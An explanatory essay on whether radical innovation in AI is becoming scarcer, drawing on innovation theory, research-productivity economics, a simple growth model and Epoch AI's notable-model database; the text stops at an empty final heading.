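# Whether radical innovation in AI slows as the field matures

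## What the claim says and what counts as radical

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence in people. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s and have changed their basic methods more than once. Many older technologies began with a period of large new ideas, followed by decades of refinement. The question is whether AI is following the same pattern, with large innovations becoming rarer as the field grows older and bigger and its members come to agree on how to work.

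The transformer and RoBERTa show the difference between a large innovation and a refinement. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a new design for neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. Earlier networks for language mostly read text one word at a time, while the transformer takes in a whole passage at once. Almost every large language model (LLM) since, including ChatGPT, uses some version of it. An LLM learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions or write. In 2019, researchers at Facebook released RoBERTa. They kept the design of BERT, an existing Google transformer, and got higher scores because they trained it longer, on more text and with better settings. People who build language models still start from the transformer, but RoBERTa changed little about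 how they work.

### The terms

Much of the vocabulary of radical and incremental innovation comes from studies of manufacturing. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) give the example of a company that makes large ceiling fans. For that company, a better blade or a stronger motor is an incremental innovation. Central air conditioning is a radical one, because it requires compressors, refrigerants and technical disciplines that are new to the company. In AI, a radical innovation is a new method or design that later work builds on and that replaces an earlier way of doing the task. An incremental innovation improves an existing method or design without changing its basic idea. Henderson and Clark stress that incremental changes often take considerable skill and have, over time, very significant economic consequences.

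A paradigm is a basic approach that most researchers in a field share for some years. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn made the word famous in 1962, when he described science as long stretches of "normal science" between occasional revolutions. The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to technology twenty years later, and *Classifications of Innovations Survey and Future Directions* (2017) likens incremental innovation in Dosi's scheme to Kuhn's normal science. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) applies Kuhn's idea to AI and finds four paradigms since the late 1960s: expert systems, which followed rules supplied by human specialists; machine learning, which found rules in curated data; deep learning, in which networks of many layers take in raw images, sound or text; and now large pre-trained models, each of which can be used for many tasks. A trained model counts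 as paradigm-level if it introduced an approach that many later models adopted.

A field is mature when it has settled on a dominant design and mostly refines it. Henderson and Clark use "dominant design" for the design that most producers come to share. Early cars, for example, ran on petrol, steam or electricity, and some had a tiller instead of a steering wheel. Once one combination won, engineers stopped reconsidering the choice of engine for every new car. Since mostly refining is part of what maturity means here, "mature fields mostly refine" is true by definition. The substantive questions are whether AI is mature and whether radical innovations have become scarcer since the transformer became the dominant design.

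### The landmarks

A handful of models and methods come up again and again in the evidence.

- The multi-layer perceptron, which the blog post Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates to 1967, is a neural network with at least one layer of units between input and output, so that it can learn patterns a single layer cannot represent.
- The LSTM (long short-term memory, 1997) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory along, with learned gates that control what stays in it.
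- AlexNet (2012) is a deep network for recognising images. It scored 84.7% in the ImageNet contest, 10.8 percentage points above the runner-up, according to Breunig, in *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed*, and set off the deep-learning boom.
- The transformer (2017) relates every item in a sequence to every other. Dhar's illustration is "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was wet", where "it" means the road; change "wet" to "tired" and "it" means the chicken. A transformer can tell the two apart.
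- BERT (2018) is a Google transformer that learned from a mass of text by filling in missing words, and that other researchers then adapted to their own tasks.
- Training on human feedback, or RLHF, has people compare a model's answers and then uses reinforcement learning (adjusting a model by reward) to push it towards the answers they prefer. It took hold with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.
- Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

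Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. A citation is one paper's reference to an earlier one, and the number of citations a paper receives roughly measures its influence. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

### Why the border is a judgement

Henderson and Clark call their own distinctions "matters of degree", and they describe the portable fan as neither radical nor incremental because it has much the same parts as the ceiling fan in a new arrangement. The transformer is a somewhat similar case. Its central mechanism, attention, was already an add-on in translation networks before 2017, and the Google team kept it while discarding much of the architecture around it. Jack Morris goes further in *There are no new ideas in AI*, a 2025 essay in Freethink. He thinks one could reasonably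 trace the mechanisms behind every big recent breakthrough to the 1990s or earlier.

Formal tests are of limited help in identifying radical inventions. Dahlin and Behrens (2005), in *When is an invention really radical?*, require a successful radical invention to be novel, unique and influential on later technology. They applied this test to 581 tennis-racket patents from 1971 to 2001, and it picked out six. Industry experts consider two of those, the oversized racket and the wide-body racket, to be radical. Judging influence on later technology takes hindsight, so nobody can apply the full test to last year's inventions.

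Two observers can also reach opposite conclusions about radical innovation in the same year if one looks at a whole product and the other at one of its parts. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) treats a complex product as a hierarchy of systems, and points out that designs in one part may change very fast while those in another stay the same.

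Reasoning models are the current example. In *Demystifying Reasoning Models*, Wolfe calls reasoning "a completely new paradigm" in LLM research, after years in which developers used a fairly fixed pipeline. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described reinforcement learning on checkable problems as the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review that Willison (2025) quotes. The practice also spread quickly. At the start of 2025, models worked step by step only when a user prompted them to, but most new ones now do so by default, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*.

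On the other hand, a reasoning model is usually still a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. The training algorithms are also the same as those used with human feedback, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* explains, and only the reward differs. With human feedback, a person might judge whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, while for a reasoning model, a program might check that the primes below 20 add up to 77. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), puts chatbots and reasoning models "on the same spectrum" and treats reasoning models as somewhat more capable versions of chatbots.

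Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to measure what the new training adds. They let a model attempt the same problem *k* times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k. With a single attempt, the models trained with reinforcement learning beat the base models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. To check whether lucky guesses might explain this, the researchers read the working behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems on another test. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. They conclude that the training makes a model reach correct answers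 more reliably but gives it no new patterns of reasoning, which would make it a refinement rather than a radical innovation.

Other groups found the opposite. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which reinforcement learning joins simple skills into chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for a curriculum method. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate "fundamental and unresolved". It suggests that the training improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the model can do. The result from Yue and colleagues is weak evidence about the largest systems, because they worked mostly with open models of 7 to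 32 billion weights and name continued scaling of reinforcement learning as one way to improve what it achieves.

Reasoning models meet half of the definition above. Later work builds on them, but the new stage adds to pre-training rather than replacing it, so one can defend calling them either radical or not radical.

There are so few AI breakthroughs to count that reclassifying one can turn a slowdown into an acceleration. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, count three in 14 years: AlexNet, the transformer and LLMs. Morris counts four over much the same period, because he treats the transformer and LLMs as one and adds human feedback and reasoning. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly enough to include deep learning, game-playing systems, chatbots and tool-using agents, so by their definition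 there has been no shift since AlexNet.

### Three versions of the claim

"Breakthroughs are getting scarcer" can mean that there are fewer of them a year, fewer per researcher, or fewer as a share of everything the field produces. People slide between these meanings, and the evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Some invented numbers show how far apart they can be:

| | Early period | Later period |
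|---|---|---|
| Radical innovations a year | 2 | 3 |
| Researchers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innovations of all kinds a year | 50 | 600 |
| Radical innovations per 100 researchers | 2 | 0.3 |
| Radical innovations as a share of all | 4% | 0.5% |

In this imaginary field the yearly number of breakthroughs has risen by half, so the first version is false. The second and third are true by a wide margin, and they are linked. If *B* is the number of radical innovations, *R* the number of researchers and *N* the number of all innovations, then *B/N* = (*B/R*) ÷ (*N/R*), which means the share equals breakthroughs per researcher divided by total output per researcher. The share can therefore fall merely because each researcher publishes more small results, even if nobody has become worse at finding large ones.

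An example of the slide is *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress*, a 2025 article from RMIT, an Australian university. Researchers there sorted more than 11 million US patents, granted or filed over half a century, by how new their content was. Total patenting grew exponentially, while the number of radical inventions has been level since the early 2000s. The article's heading for this is "More Inventions, Fewer Breakthroughs", but the number of radical inventions fell only in some fields. Outside those fields, the finding supports the share version and leaves the yearly version unproven. Researchers have studied the second version separately, looking at how much research effort each unit of progress takes. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a December 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies that question to AI.

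### Innovation and capability

None of the three versions of the claim is about capability, meaning what an AI system can do. Capability may grow quickly while the basic ideas stay the same. Shah and colleagues attribute the long-run gains to large increases in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, and Wolfe credits most of the advances before reasoning models to training larger models on more data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had essentially the same design as its predecessor but over a hundred times as many weights. Dhar, however, takes GPT-3 as a sign of a new paradigm, which complicates the division between capability and ideas.

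A new design can also fail to produce a new capability. Morris describes researchers who spent about a year on a BERT-like model that used a state-space architecture instead of a transformer, adjusting it in hundreds of ways. On the same data, it performed about as well as the transformer.

Confusing capability gains with large new ideas has already produced a bad forecast. Breunig wrote in December 2024 that further gains in language models would be "slow, incremental, and hard-fought", because the field had used up the web's text and the graphics industry's decades of work on chips. He was wrong about capability, since step-by-step reasoning improved performance across a wide range of tasks within a year. Whether he was also wrong about large new ideas depends on whether reasoning models count as one.

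### Why forecasters care

Some researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at nearly any mental task, needs an approach nobody has developed. An Astral Codex Ten post cites two of them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from large language models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to come from deep learning combined with something else. The post then considers whether the new paradigm would have to be as large an advance as the transformer or as large as deep learning itself, and estimates the wait in each case from the time since that earlier advance.

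On this reasoning, the rate at which new paradigms appear determines when AGI arrives, and only the first version of the claim bears directly on that date. Falling output per researcher need not delay AGI if enough new researchers join, and a falling share need not delay it at all. The rate also matters to safety planners. Shah and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that the current paradigm continues, and they write that a shift would force them to fundamentally reconsider that approach.

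A low rate could, however, reflect weak incentives to look for new ideas rather than a shortage of them. Astral Codex Ten expects the leading companies to set rival approaches aside while larger language models keep improving, and Shah and colleagues also expect weaker incentives to invest in alternatives as long as the current paradigm delivers. If they are right, a long gap since the last paradigm is poor evidence of how long the next would take to find once companies started looking.

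## Why breakthroughs might become scarcer, and why they might not

Two groups of researchers expect breakthroughs to become scarcer as a technology ages, for largely independent reasons. Those who study manufacturing focus on what firms do after agreeing on a design, while economists focus on the supply of ideas, which may dwindle regardless of what firms do.

### Settling on a design

William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the manufacturing account in the 1970s, and Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* later restated it with a set of industrial histories. An industry starts in a fluid phase, when firms sell varied, often custom-made products and nobody knows yet what customers will want or which technology will provide it. In the transitional phase, at least one design sells well enough to be worth standardising, and the big changes shift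 from the product to how it is made. By the specific phase, a few large firms sell nearly identical products, compete on price, and change both their products and their factories in small steps.

Radical innovation falls off as a product matures. Once buyers know what they want, a new design has to beat the old one on measures they already use, and the obvious improvements have already been made. The factory is full of special machinery for one product, so a small change in one part can force changes all along the line. Managers also reward steady, predictable gains and discourage ideas that would upset production. A better design may well be available, but established firms no longer profit from pursuing it.

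Between 1905 and 1909, Ford developed and sold five different engines, with two to six cylinders, each testing a new concept. After the Model T came out, Ford made no fundamental innovation in the product for 15 years, while output rose to two million engines a year. Light bulbs followed a similar course once they had a tungsten filament and a vacuum, in 1909. By 1955, small changes had cut the price of a 60-watt bulb from $1.60 to $0.20 and raised its light output by 175%.

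John Tilton listed 13 major product innovations in semiconductors between 1950 and 1968. Eight came in the first seven years, which accounted for less than 5% of the industry's sales over the whole period. The rate fell from slightly more than one a year to slightly less than one every two years, which supports the claim that breakthroughs per year decline as a field matures. But 13 is a small sample, and the list ends three years before the first commercial microprocessor.

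Utterback chose these industries as illustrations, and others have behaved differently. A review by Murmann and Frenken includes a study of four products, two of which (helicopters and microcomputers) did become less varied. Aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, and motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. Outside those years variety grew, because the machines came to serve more purposes. The aircraft result appears to conflict with Utterback's account, which uses the DC-3 airliner of the 1930s as a main example and finds no major innovation in commercial aircraft design from 1936 until jets appeared in the 1950s. Both findings could be right, since airliner design may have changed little while aircraft as a whole became more varied.

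### When the cycle restarts

Jets ended the DC-3's dominance, so a dominant design need not be permanent. In Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman's 1990 model, dominant designs are replaced in a cycle. A breakthrough, which they call a discontinuity, starts a period of competition between rival designs. One design wins, and improvement is then incremental until the next discontinuity restarts the competition. Murmann and Frenken contrast this with the work of Suarez and Utterback, who found that in each of seven product classes, a dominant design emerged once and lasted as long as the product had customers. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same product. If jet and propeller airliners are the same product, jets restarted the cycle, but if they are different products, the propeller airliner had one dominant design for as long as it had customers.

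The cyclical model does not predict a long-run decline in the number of breakthroughs per year. It predicts quiet periods, but does not imply that later ones last longer than earlier ones. A researcher who measures during a quiet period will find few breakthroughs even if there is no long-run decline.

Funk argues in *The Sources and Timing of Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* that incremental work is one source of new discontinuities. For example, silicon melts at a higher temperature than germanium, so silicon transistors needed more expensive furnaces. Gradual improvements in growing crystals and oxidising their surface let manufacturers cover a silicon wafer with a thin layer of oxide, and the benefit of this layer eventually outweighed the cost of the furnaces. Silicon then replaced germanium in most products.

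The integrated circuit has a similar history. Carbon was the best material for resistors and Mylar for capacitors, but as components shrank in the late 1950s, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and other engineers saw that it was worth giving them up to make every component from silicon. Funk hand-picked the industries and warns against generalising from them.

Deep learning's breakthrough depended on incremental improvements. Neural networks were decades old when AlexNet succeeded in 2012. The change was mainly in the supply of labelled images and of graphics chips, which manufacturers had improved year by year for video games. An accumulation of refinements can therefore lead to a breakthrough, though it can also be a sign that breakthroughs have stopped.

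### Whether the transformer is a dominant design

Anderson and Tushman define a dominant design as a single configuration, or a narrow range of configurations, that wins more than 50% of new sales and keeps at least half the market for four years. They add that it can be recognised only in retrospect. The transformer meets this definition on any plausible sales figures. Developers do not publish sales by architecture, but nearly all large language models are transformers, and companies have sold access to them since 2020.

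The transformer also fits most of Abernathy's older description of a dominant design, which Murmann and Frenken summarise. In his account, a dominant design spreads through almost the whole industry and forces competitors to imitate it or leave. He regarded it as a creative synthesis of features from earlier products rather than a radical innovation. The transformer did reuse an older mechanism, attention, but it replaced the networks that attention came from. It is therefore reasonable to call the transformer both a radical innovation and a dominant design.

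How far the transformer's dominance shows that AI has matured depends on the level of detail considered. Abernathy dated the internal combustion engine's victory over steam and electricity to 1902 and the V-8's victory to the 1930s, roughly three decades later. Utterback dated the Model T's emergence as a dominant design to 1909. Language models share the transformer but differ inside it, for instance in whether each word passes through all the weights or only some of them. Training methods have changed more than the architecture. Human feedback and reinforcement learning on checkable problems both spread after the transformer became dominant. If either counts as radical, then a dominant design in one part of a system did not prevent radical innovation in another.

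Other parts of the manufacturing pattern have not appeared in AI. By Utterback's account, the number of American car makers peaked at 75 in 1923, and 23 of them left the industry or merged in the next two years. There has been no comparable collapse among language model developers, and prominent developers such as Anthropic (2021) and DeepSeek (2023) started years after the transformer appeared. Some scholars apply the theory only to complex assembled goods or to mass markets. A developer can change a neural network's design by rewriting code, without rebuilding an assembly line. Still, chips and software tuned to transformers may have some of the same effect as an assembly line, and testing an alternative at full scale is expensive.

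### Fishing out and the burden of knowledge

The manufacturing account is about incentives and the cost of change, whereas fishing out is about the ideas themselves. If researchers make the easiest discoveries first, later ones will take more effort, even in an industry open to new designs.

The best-known evidence comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the paper, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), sets out the hypothesis they are testing:

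(dA/dt)/A = αS

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and α is research productivity. If α and research effort are both constant, technology grows at a constant percentage rate. Chip density grew steadily, at about 35% a year, but only because research effort kept rising while α fell by about 6.8% a year. Research effort is measured as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so spending on equipment is counted as if it had been used to hire people.

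Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at similar rates for deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they examined. For the American economy as a whole, it fell by a factor of 41 after the 1930s. A 23-fold rise in research effort accounts for most of that, and slower productivity growth for a factor of less than two. These findings support the claim that breakthroughs become scarcer per researcher, but leave open whether they become scarcer per year. For chips, the yearly rate of progress did not fall.

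In 2009, Benjamin Jones, who is not the Jones of that paper, gave a different reason for declining research productivity. He found that inventors were older when they first patented and that research teams had grown. He attributed this to the "burden of knowledge", meaning that each generation has more to learn before it reaches the edge of the field. Researchers can study for longer or specialise, and specialists need colleagues who know the rest. Larger teams also directly lower the number of discoveries per researcher, since five people may now share a discovery that one person might once have made alone.

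Unlike a shortage of ideas, the burden of knowledge can ease when a new paradigm makes old expertise unnecessary. Before 2012, people who built image-recognition systems needed considerable skill in designing by hand the features a program should look for. A newcomer who trains a deep network on raw images can do without most of that skill. A new paradigm may therefore let researchers reach the frontier sooner, at least for a while.

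### A model of the shift to refinement

A single equation can represent both mechanisms, along with the waste that occurs when researchers duplicate each other's work:

dK/dt = θ·S^λ·K^(−β)

*K* is the number of breakthroughs so far, and dK/dt is the number per year. *S* is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ captures duplication of research. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of breakthroughs per year, and when it is lower, the increase is smaller. The exponent β captures how past breakthroughs affect the difficulty of the next one. Each breakthrough makes the next one harder if β is positive, makes it easier if β is negative, and has no effect if β is zero.

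If λ = β = 1, the number of breakthroughs a year is θS/K, so K·dK = θS·dt. If S is constant and K starts at zero, integration gives K²/2 = θSt, so K = √(2θSt). The yearly rate is then √(θS/(2t)), which falls as 1/√t. A field that makes two breakthroughs in its tenth year would make one in its fortieth. Breakthroughs per researcher fall at the same pace, and so does the radical share if researchers keep producing refinements at a steady rate.

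If the number of researchers grows by 20% a year, compounded continuously, *S* is proportional to e^(0.2t). After the early years, K² also grows in proportion to e^(0.2t), so *K* grows in proportion to e^(0.1t). The number of breakthroughs a year then rises by 10% annually, while breakthroughs per researcher fall by 10%.

To get a shift from radical to incremental innovation, suppose further that incremental output grows in step with the number of researchers. The ratio of radical to incremental output then falls by 20 − 10 = 10% a year and halves in ln 2 ÷ 0.1, or about seven years. An imaginary field shows the result in round numbers:

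| Year | Researchers | Incremental innovations a year | Radical innovations a year | Radical innovations per 100 researchers | Radical share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 2% |
| 7 | 400 | 400 | 4 | 1 | 1% |
| 14 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 21 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25% |

In year 21, only one in 400 of this field's innovations is radical, compared with about one in 50 at the start. Somebody reading through that year's output would find it dull, yet the field makes eight times as many breakthroughs a year as it did at the start.

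The result depends mostly on the assumption that past discoveries slow down breakthroughs but have no effect on refinements. If refinements followed the same equation, with a stock of their own, the share would not change. The model therefore assumes much of what it seems to explain. One defense of this assumption is that every new design brings new parts to improve. But much of the evidence for fishing out comes from chip density and crop yields, which have risen largely through refinement, and the model assumes that past discoveries do not slow refinement.

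The exponents matter too. If *n* is the growth rate of the workforce, breakthroughs grow in the long run at λn/(1 + β). With β = 0 and λ = 1, they grow as fast as the workforce and the share stays constant. With β = −0.5, they grow by 40% a year and the share rises. More duplication lowers the share, which would halve in under five years with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.

If *S* stops growing, the number of breakthroughs a year starts to fall, so the yearly version of the claim becomes true for the first time. AI systems that do research could delay this by adding to *S*.

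The equation also treats all breakthroughs as one stock that only grows. If a new paradigm opens a fresh set of problems, as in Anderson and Tushman's cycle, *K* effectively resets to near zero and the rate jumps. The equation assumes that the share of researchers looking for radical ideas stays constant. Abernathy and Utterback would expect that share to drop once a dominant design appears, and a successful paradigm may reduce the variety of approaches that could produce the next one.

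### The choice of unit

Economists' estimates do not settle whether β is positive, because the sign depends on how they measure an idea's effect. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate the productivity of chip research in two ways that both fit the same historical curve. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because the yearly increase in transistors grew more than a million-fold while the number of researchers grew 18-fold.

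In the equation above, the constant productivity that Bloom and colleagues test for corresponds to λ = 1 and β = −1. Rejecting it shows only that β is greater than −1. In their chip figures, research effort grows at about 6.8% a year and transistor density at 35%, which implies that β is 6.8/35 − 1, or about −0.8. Past progress therefore made it easier to add transistors, but not by enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant without more researchers.

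For the economy as a whole, by contrast, β comes out above 1, because research effort grew by 4.3% a year while income per person grew by about 2%, and productivity growth accounts for only part of that 2%. Neither value of β is an estimate for AI breakthroughs, which people count one by one and which have no agreed size.

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy gives an example from farming. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year. Because yields were higher by the end, the annual growth rate had fallen from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would count this as ideas getting harder to find, while their critics see constant effort producing constant gains. A count of AI breakthroughs is more like the yearly gain in bushels than the growth rate. If a fixed number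 of researchers made one breakthrough every year, breakthroughs would not be getting scarcer, even though each added a smaller percentage to the total.

Guzey and colleagues also complain that the unit changes between case studies. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues use years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. The critics argue that if the unit is chosen so that output looks steady, adding researchers will always look like a fall in productivity.

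In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy defends measuring progress in percentages. In growth models, fixed resources yield a fixed number of innovations, but those resources include computers and earlier knowledge, which improve as the economy grows. Under reasonable assumptions, the same number of researchers with ever better equipment should sustain a constant percentage rate of progress, but in the data they have not.

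Clancy also considers whether researchers have turned to goals the data don't measure, such as drought resistance in crops. To explain the figures for corn, the share of research devoted to yields would need to have fallen by 83–95%, which seems too large a drop. The decline has exceptions. Cotton and wheat yields kept growing for long periods on roughly constant research, and some medical research became more productive for a time, mostly before 1990. Clancy's review lists machine learning among the fields where research productivity has fallen.

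A more serious objection for radical innovation is that most of the case studies follow only one technology each. Progress may get harder within every technology while people keep inventing new ones. Bloom and colleagues accept this but point to the economy-wide decline, since national productivity should reflect new technologies as well as old. Guzey and colleagues reject national productivity as a measure of innovation. Other factors do affect it. Clancy cites work that attributes part of its slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving around the country less.

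A study by Cauwels and Sornette, included in Clancy's review, comes closer to counting breakthroughs. They counted the exceptional physicists and life scientists listed in two reference works and found that the number relative to the population rose from 1750 to about 1950 and has fallen since. This again supports a decline per person rather than per year. But the reference works end in 2008, before the importance of some recent discoveries was clear, and the growth of team science makes it harder to credit individuals.

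### Recombination and other causes

Guzey and colleagues suggest that new ideas in general may be getting easier to find, since researchers can draw on all earlier technology and knowledge. Ten methods can be combined into 45 possible pairs and 20 methods into 190, so doubling the number of methods more than quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs are useless, and somebody still has to find the good ones, so having more pairs does not by itself make β negative. But reasoning models are a recent example of a pair that worked. They combine language models with reinforcement learning, which researchers had earlier used to train game-playing systems.

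Falling productivity may also have causes other than a shortage of ideas. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that productive firms have become less able to take market share from unproductive ones, so good inventions raise national productivity less than they used to. It draws on a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who linked census records of American firms to their patents. Patents per dollar of research at the average firm were 50% higher than in 1977. The ratio varies too much for Fort's team to be sure that it rose, but it did not show the fall that Bloom and colleagues would predict. Firms also produced three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, defined as patents whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Over the same period, the stock-market value of the average patent fell.

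This is direct evidence against the per-researcher version, though it measures dollars rather than researchers. It also counts against the share version, because breakthrough patents grew faster than patents in general. It fits poorly with the RMIT study, in which radical inventions lagged behind patenting as a whole. But the two studies define a radical invention differently and cover different years, and an average across firms need not match a national total. Firms may also have become more willing to patent their inventions.

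The market explanation works better for crops than for AI. If farmers do not buy an improved seed, yields stay the same and the research looks unproductive. But a better way of training a neural network raises its test scores whether or not anyone sells the result.

Clancy lists several explanations that concern how society organises research. Companies have withdrawn from basic science, the scientific workforce has aged, and citations have come to matter more in judging scientists. Any of these could lower output per researcher even if plenty of good ideas remained. The first explanation is hard to apply to AI, since a company's own researchers developed the transformer.

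## Year-by-year counts of notable AI models

The simplest way to test whether AI breakthroughs are becoming rarer is to count important models each year. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of more than 3,600 machine-learning models from 1950 to the present. It marks about 30% of them as notable, and Stanford University's AI Index publishes the number of notable models for each year. That number rose from 33 in 2014 to a peak of 119 in 2023, then fell to 95 by 2025. These counts are evidence mainly about whether the number of breakthroughs per year is falling, and the strength of that evidence depends on which models Epoch AI records and how it defines "notable".

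### How models get into the database

Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation, requires reliable evidence that a model exists and is relevant to machine learning. The model must also have a learning component and have been trained. The database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, because other sources confirm that it existed, even though it has no paper of its own. A historically significant work of theory about such systems doesn't qualify if it came with no trained model.

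Many radical innovations in AI are methods, which the database can include only through models that used them. Training on human feedback, for example, can enter only through models such as InstructGPT.

Epoch AI gathered the older entries from literature reviews, histories of the field, well-cited conference papers and earlier datasets. It finds new models through a weekly automated Google search, and its staff add others by hand. The most prominent releases usually appear within days, but minor ones can take months. When a developer releases several versions of a model, the staff prefer to record the one that used the most compute. They also add other versions that are notable in their own right, so one model family can have several entries.

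Epoch AI's database covers recent years much better than earlier ones. In June 2026, only 215 of its 3,545 models dated from before 2010. Epoch rates its coverage of language and vision models as fair for 2010 to 2018 and most thorough since then. For the years before 2010, it relied on textbooks and reviews, and models outside deep learning are especially sparse. The older models are therefore ones that later writers thought worth remembering, while recent models may be included because a weekly search found them. This difference makes the database of little use for comparing how many radical innovations the 1980s and the 2010s produced per year.

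### What makes a model notable

A model is notable if it meets any one of six criteria:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- More than one million people use it each month.
- It had state-of-the-art performance, meaning that it was probably the best model of its time at some task of genuine interest.
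- It has an equivalent level of historical significance.
- Epoch AI's staff judge it at least as notable as models that meet the other criteria.

The usual evidence for state-of-the-art performance is a record score on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark is recognised if it has at least 100 citations, has at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or was published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence. For example, they count GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, because its developers compared it with rival models on a weather database.

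Historical significance covers models that were a significant advance without setting any record. Many early neural networks performed worse than other methods at the time but directly influenced later work. Staff look for evidence of this in textbooks, reviews and the citations of later notable models.

A model needs to meet only one criterion to make the list, so a company can qualify by spending enough on a model or attracting a million monthly users, even if the design is somebody else's. A record score doesn't require a new design either, so a refinement such as RoBERTa can qualify on its scores. Only the historical significance criterion comes close to the definition of a paradigm-level model, and citations are a rough proxy for it.

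Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, shows that the criteria overlap. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, lists it as an example under four of them: historical significance, use, citations and cost. Its estimated training cost was $1.1 million, only just above the minimum for the cost criterion. Yet it is a transformer tuned with human feedback, and both methods were already standard.

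The cost threshold rises as the industry spends more. In the copy of the data used in *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student report at the University of Calgary, the most expensive model cost about $388 million. One per cent of that is $3.9 million, so a new model would have to cost nearly four times the basic minimum to qualify this way. The number of models above the threshold still depends on budgets, which can grow without any new ideas.

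### Changes in the definition

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, set the citation threshold at more than 1,000 citations, while the documentation of June 2026 gives more than 5,000. The threshold changed at some point between those dates, but there is no public record of when. The June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025 entries in Epoch AI's *Changelog* don't mention it. In October 2026, the list of common questions on the main data page still gave 1,000.

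A model with 3,000 citations and no other claim to notability would have counted under the old rule but not under the new one. The new threshold is high, since Malik found that half of the models with a recorded citation figure had 409 citations or fewer.

It is unclear from the documentation whether Epoch AI applied the higher threshold to every entry or left old tags in place. If it applied the threshold to every entry, the years within one edition of the AI Index are comparable with each other, but a total from an older edition may be based on the lower threshold. If it left old tags in place, older models had to meet a lower threshold than recent ones, even within a single edition.

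The training cost criterion was also added later. The 2024 guide listed only record scores, citations, historical relevance and use, but by October 2024 Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* included high training cost among the criteria. Training has become far more expensive over time, so this criterion adds mostly recent models. The stricter citation rule favors older models, because recent papers have had less time to collect 5,000 citations.

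The notable set has kept growing despite the higher threshold. It had over 800 models in October 2024 and 981 in March 2026. *Data Dictionary*, the documentation for a separate project that uses the same file, gives 1,011 for 2 May 2026, and by November 2026 Epoch AI had recorded at least one criterion for 1,128 models. Some of this growth comes from new releases, and the rest comes from staff adding models from earlier years, which changes totals already published.

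The American and Chinese figures for 2024 show how large these revisions can be. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, listed 40 notable models for the United States in 2024 and 15 for China. The next edition, the *AI Index Report 2026*, gives 50 and 30 for 2025 and reports that releases fell in every major region that year, so its figures for 2024 must be above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China. The Chinese figure for 2024 must therefore have more than doubled between editions. Combining the older edition's figure for 2024 with the newer edition's figure for 2025 would show American output rising by a quarter, although the newer edition reports a fall.

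### The yearly totals

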